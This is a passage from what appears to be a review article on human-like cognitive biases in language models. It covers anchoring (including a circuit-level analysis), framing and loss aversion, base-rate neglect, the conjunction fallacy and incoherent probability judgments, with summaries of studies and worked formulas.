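Huang and colleagues deliberately chose questions that the models did not already know the answers to. This makes sense for eliciting anchoring, but their percentages are weak evidence about facts that models know well, such as the height of Mount Everest, which a model has read thousands of times and can recall without needing a hint.

A model's susceptibility to anchoring seems to depend on its confidence rather than its accuracy. In *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models* (2026), Hillary Owusu and Naomi Feldman found that models could resist an anchor when they were confident of a wrong answer. Models with low confidence remained susceptible even when their answers were accurate. So anchoring doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks the relevant fact, since a model can favour the right answer so weakly that an irrelevant number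 changes its response.

Extra information does not reliably reduce anchoring either. Huang and colleagues gave two small models useful background that did not include the answer. On the two-step questions, the share that counted as anchored fell from 43% to 38% for Qwen2.5 7B but rose from 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 8B. On the irrelevant-number questions, it rose for both models, from 29% to 62% in Llama's case.

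Some quantities are invented for the test, such as the marketing manager's budget in the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. They have no true value that a model could have learned, and the anchor may be the only number in the prompt. A model is therefore likely to come closest to copying the anchor on these items, which may help explain why the newer models that Kraishan tested on items of this kind still showed anchoring in the human direction.

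### Inside the models

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, looked at the probabilities that models assign to possible answers, instead of the answers they happen to write. The six models were small and mostly old, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. The questions were variations on the one about African countries in the United Nations, and each prompt had four parts: a scene with a roulette wheel, a comparison question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor itself. For every answer from 0% to 100%, Valencia-Clavijo calculated how probable the model considered it. (The original African question served only as a check, because the models may have met it in training.)

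To find out how much the anchor contributed, Valencia-Clavijo removed parts of the prompt in every possible combination and calculated a quantity called the Banzhaf value:

β = (1/8) × Σ [v(S with the anchor) − v(S without the anchor)]

Here S is one of the eight combinations of the other three parts, and v is the logarithm of the probability of a given answer. β is the average change in v when the anchor is added. Most models gave higher estimates after higher anchors, but the anchor's measured contribution did not always change along with the estimates. One reason for caution about this mismatch is that half of the eight combinations leave out the request for an estimate, so the average includes many prompts that nobody would write.

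Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced the anchoring effect through the network. They converted 100 questions from a database of human anchoring experiments to multiple choice, with nine options that included the correct answer and both anchors. A sentence about a slot machine introduced the anchor. In the control version, a string of Xs replaced the number. They tested two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, each before and after post-training.

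Low anchors lowered the average answer and high anchors raised it in all four cases. Unlike the SynAnchors scores, these shifts have a direction. The options run roughly from the low anchor to the high one, so adding the sizes of the two shifts gives an approximate anchoring index. The index is 0.34 for Qwen after post-training, 0.25 for Qwen before it, and less than 0.1 for both versions of Llama. The format also strongly affects the result. When the researchers cut the options from nine to two, the post-trained Qwen's answers moved away from the anchors.

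For the internal analysis, Owusu and colleagues measured how far the correct answer was ahead of the anchor:

m = logit(correct answer) − logit(anchor)

A logit is the raw score a model gives an option before converting the scores into probabilities. The slot machine sentence reduced m in every model. The researchers ranked the connections between the network's components by their estimated contribution to this drop. To check the ranking, they ran the control prompt, kept the top-ranked connections unchanged, and overwrote everything else with values from the run with the anchor. If m stayed near its control value, the top-ranked connections accounted for the effect.

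A small fraction of the connections recovered most of the difference. The best ranking of connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means recovering more of the difference with less of the network. Rankings of whole components scored between 0.36 and 0.71. So the effect seems to depend on particular paths through the network rather than on a few "biased" components. About two-thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for low and high anchors, and a set found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other.

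For low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the original Qwen recovered 92% of the difference. Using the top 5% from the post-trained version instead recovered only 29%. A repair that worked on a model before post-training might therefore fail afterwards.

Researchers disagree somewhat about where anchoring happens in the stack of layers through which a language model processes text. Huang and colleagues examined ten questions in a single Llama model and found that the anchor mattered only in the early layers. Owusu and colleagues also found the effect fairly early in Llama, but in Qwen they found it in the middle and later layers, so the early location seems specific to Llama.

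The same connections may also carry numbers that the model should use, such as the prices in a list it has been asked to read. If so, blocking those connections would do more harm than good.

### Whether it is rational to use the only number available

Thorstad doubts that researchers have shown anchoring bias in models. He argues that anchoring is a bias only if the anchor is arbitrary or has more influence than it deserves. House buyers reasonably offer more when the listing price is higher, because listing prices carry information about what houses are worth.

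Thorstad's main target is a code-generation experiment in Jones and Steinhardt's *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022). They placed a misleading function before a programming task. The function began with lines from the correct solution, then continued with faulty lines that a model might copy. Two early coding models, Codex and CodeGen, became less accurate and often repeated the faulty lines. Thorstad replies that the function was plainly relevant to the task, so Jones and Steinhardt would need to show that the models relied on it too heavily, which they did not try to do. He adds that even an irrelevant anchor would deserve some presumption of relevance, because the models had learned from prompts that were mostly honest and helpful.

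This seems right about the code experiment, and it applies equally to Lou and Sun's expert opinions and to a seller's opening offer. Like Gigerenzer's objection, it is weaker when the number is plainly random, such as one from a slot machine. The presumption of relevance also no longer holds once the user says to ignore the number, yet Lou and Sun's models kept using it. The explanation also fits poorly with a 1999 experiment on people by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, which used social security numbers as anchors. About a third of the participants said they had found the number informative. If believing the anchor was relevant caused the effect, these participants should have followed it most, but they followed it much less than the others did.

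A little algebra shows why the index alone can't settle the matter. Suppose a model's own best guess is g, with uncertainty τ (a standard deviation), and the anchor a is a hint whose typical error is σ. If both errors follow a bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × a + (1 − w) × g, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Changing the anchor from low to high moves this estimate by w times the distance between the anchors, so w equals the anchoring index. An index of 0.52 for Mount Everest would be rational for someone who thought the hint was about as reliable as their own guess. If the anchor is a random number, the rational index is zero, however little the person knows.

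The experiment to settle the question would therefore vary the model's knowledge and the source of the number independently. The questions would range from facts that the model states identically every time, through facts it knows roughly, to invented quantities. The experimenter could estimate τ by asking each question many times without an anchor and measuring the spread of the answers. The same numbers would then appear either as the output of a slot machine or as a figure from a source with a stated typical error. With a typical error of 10 units, rational estimates would produce these index values:

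| The model's knowledge | Its own uncertainty (τ) | Source with a typical error of 10 | Slot machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of the fact | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Rough idea | 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Invented quantity | 100 | 0.99 | 0 |

If Thorstad is right, models' index values should be close to those in both columns. If models have a genuine anchoring bias, their index values in the slot machine column should also rise as their knowledge falls. The other column would provide the test of over-use that he asks for, since a model with an index of 0.8 where 0.5 is rational gave the source too much weight. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so the spread of its answers may understate its uncertainty. The invented quantities should therefore include some for which the model has no obvious default guess.

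Researchers have already built part of this. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked current models 50 factual questions with anchors 1.5 times too high or too low, and attributed the same numbers either to a random number generator or to a reliable reference source. Subtracting the index for one source from the index for the other shows how much the source affects the model's answers. But all 50 questions have true answers that a model might know, so the design still lacks the invented quantities, where the two explanations differ most.

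## Framing, loss aversion and choices under risk

Like people, language models sometimes choose differently when the same facts are worded as a gain or as a loss. The evidence is less consistent than for anchoring. Framing effects in models were large in some experiments, absent in others, and reversed in one. Loss aversion comes from the same theory but is a separate bias, and recent models show little of it.

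### The disease problem and prospect theory

In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem, an outbreak threatens to kill 600 people and participants choose between two programmes. One group reads that the first programme will save 200 people, while the second has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The other group reads that 400 people will die under the first programme, while the second has a one-in-three chance that nobody will die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 will. Both versions describe the same programmes. In the original experiment, 72% of the first group chose the sure option, but only 22% of the second group did.

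Prospect theory explains the switch with a value function, which turns a gain or loss of size x into a subjective value:

value of a gain = x^0.88

value of a loss = −λ × x^0.88

Because the exponent is below 1, each extra dollar or life counts for a little less than the one before, which is called diminishing sensitivity. The coefficient λ measures loss aversion. The standard human estimates are 0.88 for the exponent and 2.25 for λ (Marks and Vollberg, 2026, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*).

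Consider a coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100. It is worth $25 on average, but to someone with these values it is worth

½ × 150^0.88 − ½ × 2.25 × 100^0.88 ≈ 41 − 65 = −24,

so they refuse it. They would accept only if the prize were at least $251 or so. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this calculation leaves out.)

Researchers often estimate λ more simply, by ignoring the exponent and looking at which bets someone accepts. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) does this for ChatGPT and Qwen, using lotteries with a fixed gain of $6 and a range of losses. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5, its λ is the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35.

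### The same outcomes as gains and as losses

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper contains a cleaner demonstration with money. In one version, people receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for sure and a coin flip that pays another $1,000 or nothing. In the other, they receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for sure and a coin flip that costs them $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the sure $500 in the first version and the coin flip in the second.

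This breaks expected utility theory, the economist's usual standard of rational choice, which judges gambles by the wealth a person ends up with. If someone starts with w, the sure option leaves them with w + 1,500 in both versions. The coin flip leaves them with w + 1,000 or w + 2,000 in both versions. They should therefore take the sure option both times if

u(w + 1,500) > ½ × u(w + 1,000) + ½ × u(w + 2,000)

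and the coin flip both times if the inequality runs the other way. Here u is the usefulness of a given amount of wealth to that person. It can describe a cautious person or a reckless one, but it can't produce a switch unless the two sides are exactly equal.

Prospect theory predicts the switch because it measures gains and losses from a person's wealth after the gift. A sure gain of $500 has a value of about 237 and the coin flip about 218, so people should prefer the sure gain. For losses, both values are multiplied by −λ, which makes the coin flip less painful. This happens whatever the size of λ, so the switch comes from diminishing sensitivity rather than loss aversion, as it does in the disease problem. A model could therefore show a strong framing effect without being loss averse.

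### Sixteen questions for twelve models

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models this pair of gambles and other classic psychology questions. Six of the sixteen questions concern preferences: diminishing sensitivity, loss aversion, probability weighting, narrow framing (judging each gamble in isolation), ambiguity aversion (avoiding unknown odds) and hyperbolic discounting (giving extra weight to immediate rewards). The other ten concern beliefs. Three test whether the model neglects sample size, two test overconfidence, and the rest cover base rates, the conjunction fallacy, the gambler's fallacy, confirmation bias and anchoring.

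The researchers tested three models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta: a large, advanced model, a smaller version of it and an older model. They asked every question 100 times and classed each answer as rational, human-like (the error that most people make) or other.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
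|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

On the pair of gambles above, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro switched in the human direction all 100 times, even though both versions were in the same prompt. Llama 3 70B never switched. On the loss aversion question, GPT-4 and Llama always gave the rational answer, while Claude gave the human-like answer 66% of the time and Gemini 88%.

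Advanced models were 27 percentage points more likely than older ones to give a human-like answer to a preference question, and 41 points more likely to give a rational answer to a belief question. Large models were also 24 points more likely than small ones to answer belief questions rationally. On preference questions, they were 33 points less likely to answer rationally, but their 22-point increase in human-like answers was not statistically significant.

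So the evidence that preferences become more human-like is stronger for newer models than for larger ones. The size comparison is also weak because it treats GPT-4o as the small version of GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, and the paper's own table lists GPT-4o as the newer of the two, with a higher score on a general knowledge test. Six preference questions are also a small basis for a general pattern.

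The labels "rational" and "human-like" also need care. Bini and colleagues count only choosing the sure option in both versions as rational, and class choosing the coin flip in both as "other". But expected utility theory allows either, since it doesn't require people to dislike risk. "Human-like" means matching the majority, but a model that gives the majority's answer 100 times out of 100 is not behaving like a sample of 100 people, who would disagree with one another.

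Bini and colleagues conjecture that preferences became more human-like partly because developers relied more on human feedback in post-training, which rewards models for answers that people like. They suggest that belief answers improved because more data and computing power helped models find the statistically correct answer. The experiment doesn't directly support either conjecture. All twelve models had some training on human feedback, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. The belief questions are also textbook problems with published solutions, which a larger model might simply have memorized. For questions about whether to gamble, textbooks give no correct answer and only report what most people chose.

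Telling the models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility raised rational answers by only about 4 points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. On the three questions based on prospect theory, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to this instruction brought no significant improvement, and adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with advice to avoid the mistakes it described, reduced rational answers by 29 points. Describing a bias in the prompt may have made the models more likely to reproduce it.

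### Loss aversion in newer models

The paper is from January 2026, but the models it tested date from 2022 to 2024, and tests of newer models have found different preferences. Marks and Vollberg gave nine models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5, many choices between a sure amount and a coin flip, with stakes of up to £12. Five of the nine, including these four, took the coin flip at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. When the two options were worth the same, most models preferred the sure one.

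The estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. With the human exponent, a model at the top of that range would risk $100 only if it could win at least about $169, and one at the bottom would do so for about $86. The standard human estimate implies $251. However, Chapman and colleagues found that about half of Americans give losses less weight than gains, so a λ near 1 may be close to the typical American's.

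Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each outcome would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Eight of the nine clearly rated gains as more intense than equal losses, whereas people doing the same task rate them about equally. Gemini 3 Flash rated small gains about four times as intensely as small losses. But when GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated many outcomes in a single prompt, the asymmetry disappeared for GPT-5 nano and reversed for Kimi K2.5. The models' choices also did not follow their ratings, so asking a model how it would feel about a loss is a poor way to find out whether it will avoid one.

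### Why the framing results disagree

Three recent experiments on framing reached three different results.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used the disease problem and three similar scenarios about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. They wrote a gain version and a loss version of each scenario, without naming the experiment. All six models chose the sure option less often in the loss version, by 27 to 79 percentage points. GPT-4.1, for example, chose it 100% of the time when the wording described gains and 38% when it described losses.

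Bose (2026) also used the disease problem in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, and found a gap of only 2 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B when the prompt did not name the experiment. The seven models in Kraishan's study moved in the opposite direction from people, with an average score of −0.34.

| Study | Type of question | Answer format | Models | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandramouli and Gernand | Sure outcome or gamble | One letter, no working | Six, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick | Human direction, 27 to 79 points |
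| Bose | Sure outcome or gamble | Short structured answer | gpt-oss-120B | 2 points |
| Kraishan | Management decision | 7 or 11 numbered options | Seven, with and without reasoning | Reversed, −0.34 |

The first two results probably differ partly because gpt-oss-120B is a reasoning model, whereas Chandramouli and Gernand switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning and asked for a single letter. Reasoning doesn't explain Kraishan's result, though, because the effect was also reversed in the models without reasoning. The type of question and the answer scale are more plausible causes. A manager's decision on an 11-point scale leaves room for small adjustments in either direction and need not involve a gamble. Kraishan does not claim to know which difference from earlier studies is responsible. Giving the same models both kinds of question would help identify the cause.

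A second reason is that a choice between two options can hide a shift in the probabilities a model gives them. In Bose's experiment, the model nearly always chose the sure option in both versions, so its choices could show little effect of the wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) examines Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option as well as a choice. Jev chose the sure option in nearly every run with either wording, but the loss wording raised the probability it gave to the risky option by an average of 34 points. An experimenter who recorded only the choices would have concluded that framing had almost no effect.

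In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly chose the gamble that paid more on average and were insensitive to framing, while conversational models were more sensitive to framing than people were. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was an important cause of the difference.

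But their measure of framing differs from the one in the disease problem. If p is how often someone chooses a particular gamble, their score is

consistency = 1 − average of |p(gains) − (1 − p(losses))|

As written, this formula gives a perfect score to someone who always chooses a gamble when it involves gains and never chooses it when it involves losses. That makes sense if the loss version turns each prize into an equal loss, since the gamble with the larger prizes then has the larger losses. But the formula also gives a perfect score to someone who takes a sure gain and gambles to avoid a sure loss, which is the pattern prospect theory predicts. This may partly explain why people scored as less sensitive to framing than conversational models.

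The result is still informative about how reasoning models choose, because a model that calculates averages has little reason to be swayed by wording when one option is clearly better. In the disease problem, however, both programmes save 200 people on average, so the model has to choose on some other basis. Many recent models seem to prefer the sure option, which would lead to the same choice under both wordings.

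More information reduces the framing effect in some models. Chandramouli and Gernand let models read up to four of seven cards about the options before choosing. With four cards, the framing gap fell from 62 points to 4 in GPT-4.1 and from 79 to 32 in Llama 4 Maverick, but rose from 60 to 66 in GPT-4o mini. One card described outcomes as saved and another described them as lost, so a model that read both saw both wordings. This resembles the human experiment in which the framing effect disappeared once the description gave both sides of the sure option. But most of the cards also gave reasons to avoid the gamble, and a model that follows those reasons will choose the sure option more often under either wording.

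Chandramouli and Gernand also collected answers from 198 students. The students always saw the gain scenarios first, and the loss scenarios were about different topics, so the comparison can't show whether the models amplify the human effect.

### Medical decisions and everyday advice

*Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024, *NEJM AI*) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on clinical cases designed to elicit ten biases. The prompts told the models to answer as 500 clinicians with different specialties and levels of experience. GPT-4 recommended surgery for lung cancer in 75% of its answers when the case gave survival statistics, and in 12% when it gave the equivalent mortality statistics.

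That is a gap of 63 points, compared with 34 points in earlier studies of physicians given a similar scenario, according to Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, a news report on the study. GPT-4 also showed a larger bias than clinicians on most of the other cases. In one, it rated a treatment as inappropriate 85% of the time if the patient later died and never if the patient recovered. The exception was base-rate neglect, where GPT-4 showed almost no bias.

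These results suggest that GPT-4 amplified several human biases, but the doctors' figures come from earlier research, not from a new side-by-side test of doctors and models on the same cases. The 500 simulated clinicians were 500 prompts to one model, and their assigned characteristics made little difference. Both models are now old, and only GPT-4 showed a framing effect on the lung cancer case; Gemini did not.

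In a follow-up study, *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) warned an OpenAI model to keep cognitive biases in mind. Its answers became 50% longer and discussed biases over 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%. Because the answers discussed bias so often, a doctor reading them could easily think they were less biased than they were.

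Models' choices between gambles may also be a poor guide to the advice they give. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They compared the models' choices between lotteries and sure payments, their answers to questionnaires about risk, and their advice on dilemmas that people had written, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. Answers to the questionnaires predicted how risky a model's advice was, but choices between lotteries and sure payments did not. The lotteries involved only gains, so the finding doesn't bear directly on loss aversion or framing, but it is a reason to test framing in requests for advice as well as in gambles.

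In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models high-stakes questions, stating the same probability as a gain or as a loss. The wording changed the type of recommendation in 32.4% of cases, more than repeated answers to the same prompt would vary by chance. The models seldom reversed their advice outright, and most changes were to or from an uncertain answer. Converting the probabilities to a standard form substantially reduced the effect, so this is a more promising remedy than telling a model to be rational or warning it about bias.

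## Base rates, conjunctions and other probability judgments

Many questions about probability have a correct answer, whereas the choice to accept a gamble is partly a matter of taste. People get some of the simplest probability questions wrong, and so did GPT-3 in 2022. The best current models mostly get them right, even when the problems are newly written. Smaller models still make some of the human errors, and the probabilities that models give to related statements aren't always consistent with each other.

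### Base-rate neglect

Suppose that 1% of people have a disease. A test detects it in 90% of the people who have it, and gives a false alarm in 10% of the people who don't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a randomly chosen person with a positive result has the disease is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 8.3%

People often give a much higher answer, closer to the 90% hit rate, because they neglect the base rate. Healthy people outnumber sick people by 99 to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false positives than true positives.

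The problem is easier in natural frequencies, which are counts of people instead of percentages. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 who don't have it, 990 test positive. So 90 of the 1,080 people who test positive have the disease, again 8.3%. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported in 1995 that people reason better with counts like these. This fits Gigerenzer's complaint that experimenters blame the mind for difficulties that come from the question. But as Jhang points out, counts also leave less to calculate, so the improvement may come partly from easier arithmetic.

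### The Linda problem

In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. People tended to rate "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". This is the conjunction fallacy. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so for any two statements A and B,

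P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Tversky and Kahneman again attributed this to judging by resemblance, since Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig thought the wording might explain the error, because "bank tellers and feminists" can mean the bank tellers plus the feminists, a larger group than the bank tellers alone. In 2001 Hertwig and Kahneman ran joint experiments to settle the dispute, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, but the results were mixed.

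Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated those experiments in a preregistered study of 1,032 people. Each participant read about Linda and about James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family, then estimated how many of 100 people like each character belonged to a given category. The category varied between groups, and one group got the phrase "and are", which rules out Hertwig's alternative reading.

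| Category | Linda (average) | James (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Likely one alone (feminists; artists) | 58.4 | 36.2 |
| Unlikely one alone (bank tellers; Republicans) | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 19.6 | 15.6 |

For Linda, the estimate for both categories together was about twice the estimate for bank tellers alone (d = 0.49), and the clearer wording made no difference. There was no conjunction effect for James. The fallacy therefore seems real, but it seems to depend on the example.

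Fintan Costello and Paul Watts argued in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) that people follow probability theory but with random noise in their estimates, which might explain the difference. They note that the fallacy is more frequent when one part is much more probable than the other. The gap between the two parts was 49 points for Linda and 18 for James, which fits, though two examples prove little. But noise that affected every estimate equally would leave the averages in the right order, so explaining the Linda result requires an extra assumption, such as more noise in judgments about two things at once.

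*Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives the classical reason for calling such answers errors, which is that a person whose probabilities break the rules is exposed to a sure loss. Suppose someone believes both averages for Linda, rounded to 10% for bank teller and 19% for feminist bank teller. They would pay 19 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and accept 10 cents for one that pays $1 if she is a bank teller. After both trades they are 9 cents down and can't win it back, because whenever the ticket they bought pays $1, they also owe $1 on the one they sold.

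### The record of earlier models

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 twelve classic problems, including the Linda problem, where it chose the feminist bank teller, as people do. It also made the same error as people on a problem about sample size, answering that a small and a large hospital were equally likely to record more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The small hospital is more likely to, because small samples vary more. But GPT-3 did not neglect the base rate in a problem about a taxi accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue.

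All twelve of GPT-3's answers to the original problems were either correct or the mistake that people usually make. When Binz and Schulz changed the problems slightly, its answers looked less like human reasoning. In one changed problem, the city had no black cabs, but GPT-3 gave a 20% chance that the cab in the accident was black. Binz and Schulz suspected that its training data had included the original problems or similar ones.

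ChatGPT still committed the conjunction fallacy in its first months. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) gave it the same conjunction problem 20 times. It chose the conjunction 18 times, and 10 of 20 people made the same choice.

Other reasoning errors were already declining. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, wrote 150 new problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days. Asked when the cave was half full, people are tempted to say 30 days, but the correct answer is 59. The last GPT-3 model gave the tempting answer to 80% of the problems, people to 55%, ChatGPT-3.5 to 15%, and ChatGPT-4 to none. None of these problems involves a base rate or a conjunction, so they are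 only indirect evidence about the errors discussed here. Bini and colleagues' belief questions are more direct evidence, and the advanced models mostly gave rational answers to those too.

Models of that period often made mistakes that people don't typically make. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) found that most incorrect answers were not the typical human mistake. GPT-3.5 made the typical human mistake more often than any other model they tested, but in only 21.7% of cases.

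### Newly written problems for current models

Jhang's November 2026 study is the most informative test of current models. Jhang published the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and wrote new problems for both biases. The study tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning, and the open models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 8B.

For base rates, Jhang wrote 20 scenarios like the disease example and varied the numbers. The base rate was 1%, 10% or 30%, and the test was either the one above or a better one with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate. The correct answers ranged from 8.3% to 87.3%. Each scenario appeared once with percentages and once with natural frequencies.

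Jhang measured the average error and also how far the answers moved with the base rate. Bayes' rule becomes a simple sum when one uses the logarithm of the odds:

log odds after the test = log odds before the test + log(hit rate / false alarm rate)

On this scale, a model's answers plotted against the base rate have a slope of 1 if it follows the rule and 0 if it ignores the base rate. With percentages, all the slopes were between 1.000 and 1.002, and the answers were off by a small fraction of a percentage point. Natural frequencies brought little improvement because the answers were already almost exact. The models had done so well in the pilot that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests on base rates and only described the results.

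To test conjunctions, Jhang wrote 20 character sketches. One describes Tomasz, who spends nearly every weekend hiking with a camera and a field guide and lists every bird species he sees. The models judged how likely he was to belong to a birdwatching club (A), drive a long-haul truck (B), do both, or do at least one. They made these four judgments either in separate calls or together in one. The measure is the average of P(A and B) − P(B), which should never be positive.

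| Model | Average error on base rates (points) | P(A and B) − P(B), separate calls | P(A and B) − P(B), same call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.002 | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.002 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.002 | +0.1 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.002 | −1.1 | −4.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.003 | +9.6 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.022 | +13.0 | −2.8 |

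The three commercial models showed no conjunction error on average. Separate calls moved their answers 2.3 to 3.4 points in the direction of the fallacy. That shift was statistically significant, but smaller than the 5 points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest meaningful difference. These averages could hide violations on particular sketches.

The two open models did commit the error when the statements were in separate calls. Their excesses of 9.6 and 13.0 points are similar to the 8.9 points in the human replication with Linda, but the sketches and questions differ too much to say that either model amplifies the bias. On average, the excess disappeared when all four statements were in the same prompt. Many of Tversky and Kahneman's participants, by contrast, ranked the conjunction higher even with both statements in front of them.

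### GPT-5 and people on the same questions

Jhang did not test people on these problems. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) directly compares people with GPT-5, an older model. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, psychologists had asked Americans for 78 probabilities each, such as the chance that Biden would win Ohio, or that he would win both Ohio and Missouri. GPT-5 later answered the same questions once for each of 553 of these participants. The prompt gave the model that person's age, gender, education and state, and told it to answer as if the result were still unknown.

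People rated a conjunction as more probable than at least one of its parts in 58.5% of their judgments, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. In over a third of their errors, people rated the conjunction above both parts, which GPT-5 almost never did. When people estimated the probabilities of Trump and Biden winning the same state, the sum differed from 100% by an average of 25 points, while GPT-5's estimates added up to almost exactly 100%.

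The 18.8% isn't comparable with Jhang's averages, because it includes any excess, even a single point on a scale of 0 to 100. When the two probabilities are close, random noise alone will produce many such violations in both people and models. The size of the human errors on other questions suggests that the excesses weren't all just a point or so. The probabilities of the four possible combinations of results in two states should total 100%, but people missed that total by 125 points on average.

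GPT-5 could see its last seven answers, which would help it keep related answers consistent and may have affected its score. Its training data also probably included the election result, but it wasn't simply repeating that result, since it gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, which Biden won. The invented identities made little difference, so the 553 sessions are closer to one respondent answering many times than to 553 respondents. The violation rate depended strongly on which of two sets of three states the questions were about, and other states might produce a different rate.

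### Probabilities that do not fit together

A model can avoid the conjunction fallacy and still give probabilities that contradict one another. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of LLaMA-2 about pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. They asked for each probability separately and then combined the answers into sums that must equal zero, including

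Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Z₃ = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

In people, sums like Z₁, with as many plus signs as minus signs, come out close to zero. Sums like Z₃, with one extra plus, come out too high, and sums with two extra pluses come out about twice as high. All four models showed this pattern, but the larger models' sums were closer to zero.

Zhu and Griffiths explain it with a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian sampler. In this theory, people imagine N cases, count how many fit, and pull the result towards 50% because N is small:

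average judgment = (N × θ + β) / (N + 2β)

Here θ is the underlying probability, and β sets the strength of the pull. With N = 8 and β = 1, an underlying 30% becomes 34%, 20% becomes 26%, and 50% stays at 50%. If those are the three terms of Z₃, the underlying values add up correctly (30 + 20 − 50 = 0), but the judgments give 34 + 26 − 50 = 10. Each judgment includes a constant 10 points, and these constants cancel only when as many terms are added as subtracted.

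The same formula can produce the conjunction fallacy without relying on resemblance, if people imagine fewer cases for a conjunction than for a simple statement. With N = 8, an underlying probability of 5% for "bank teller" becomes an estimate of 14%, while with N = 3, an underlying 4% for "feminist bank teller" becomes about 22%.

The match between models and people is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it looks. As Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge, someone who answered 50% to everything would produce the same pattern, so any tendency to give middling answers will look human on this test. A related human pattern did not appear in some newer models. According to *Beyond Calibration*, people's probabilities for three or more possibilities that cover every case usually add up to more than 100%. When Jhang asked four models, with reasoning switched off, about three such possibilities in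 separate calls, the total averaged 100.3%.

### Numbers inside a story

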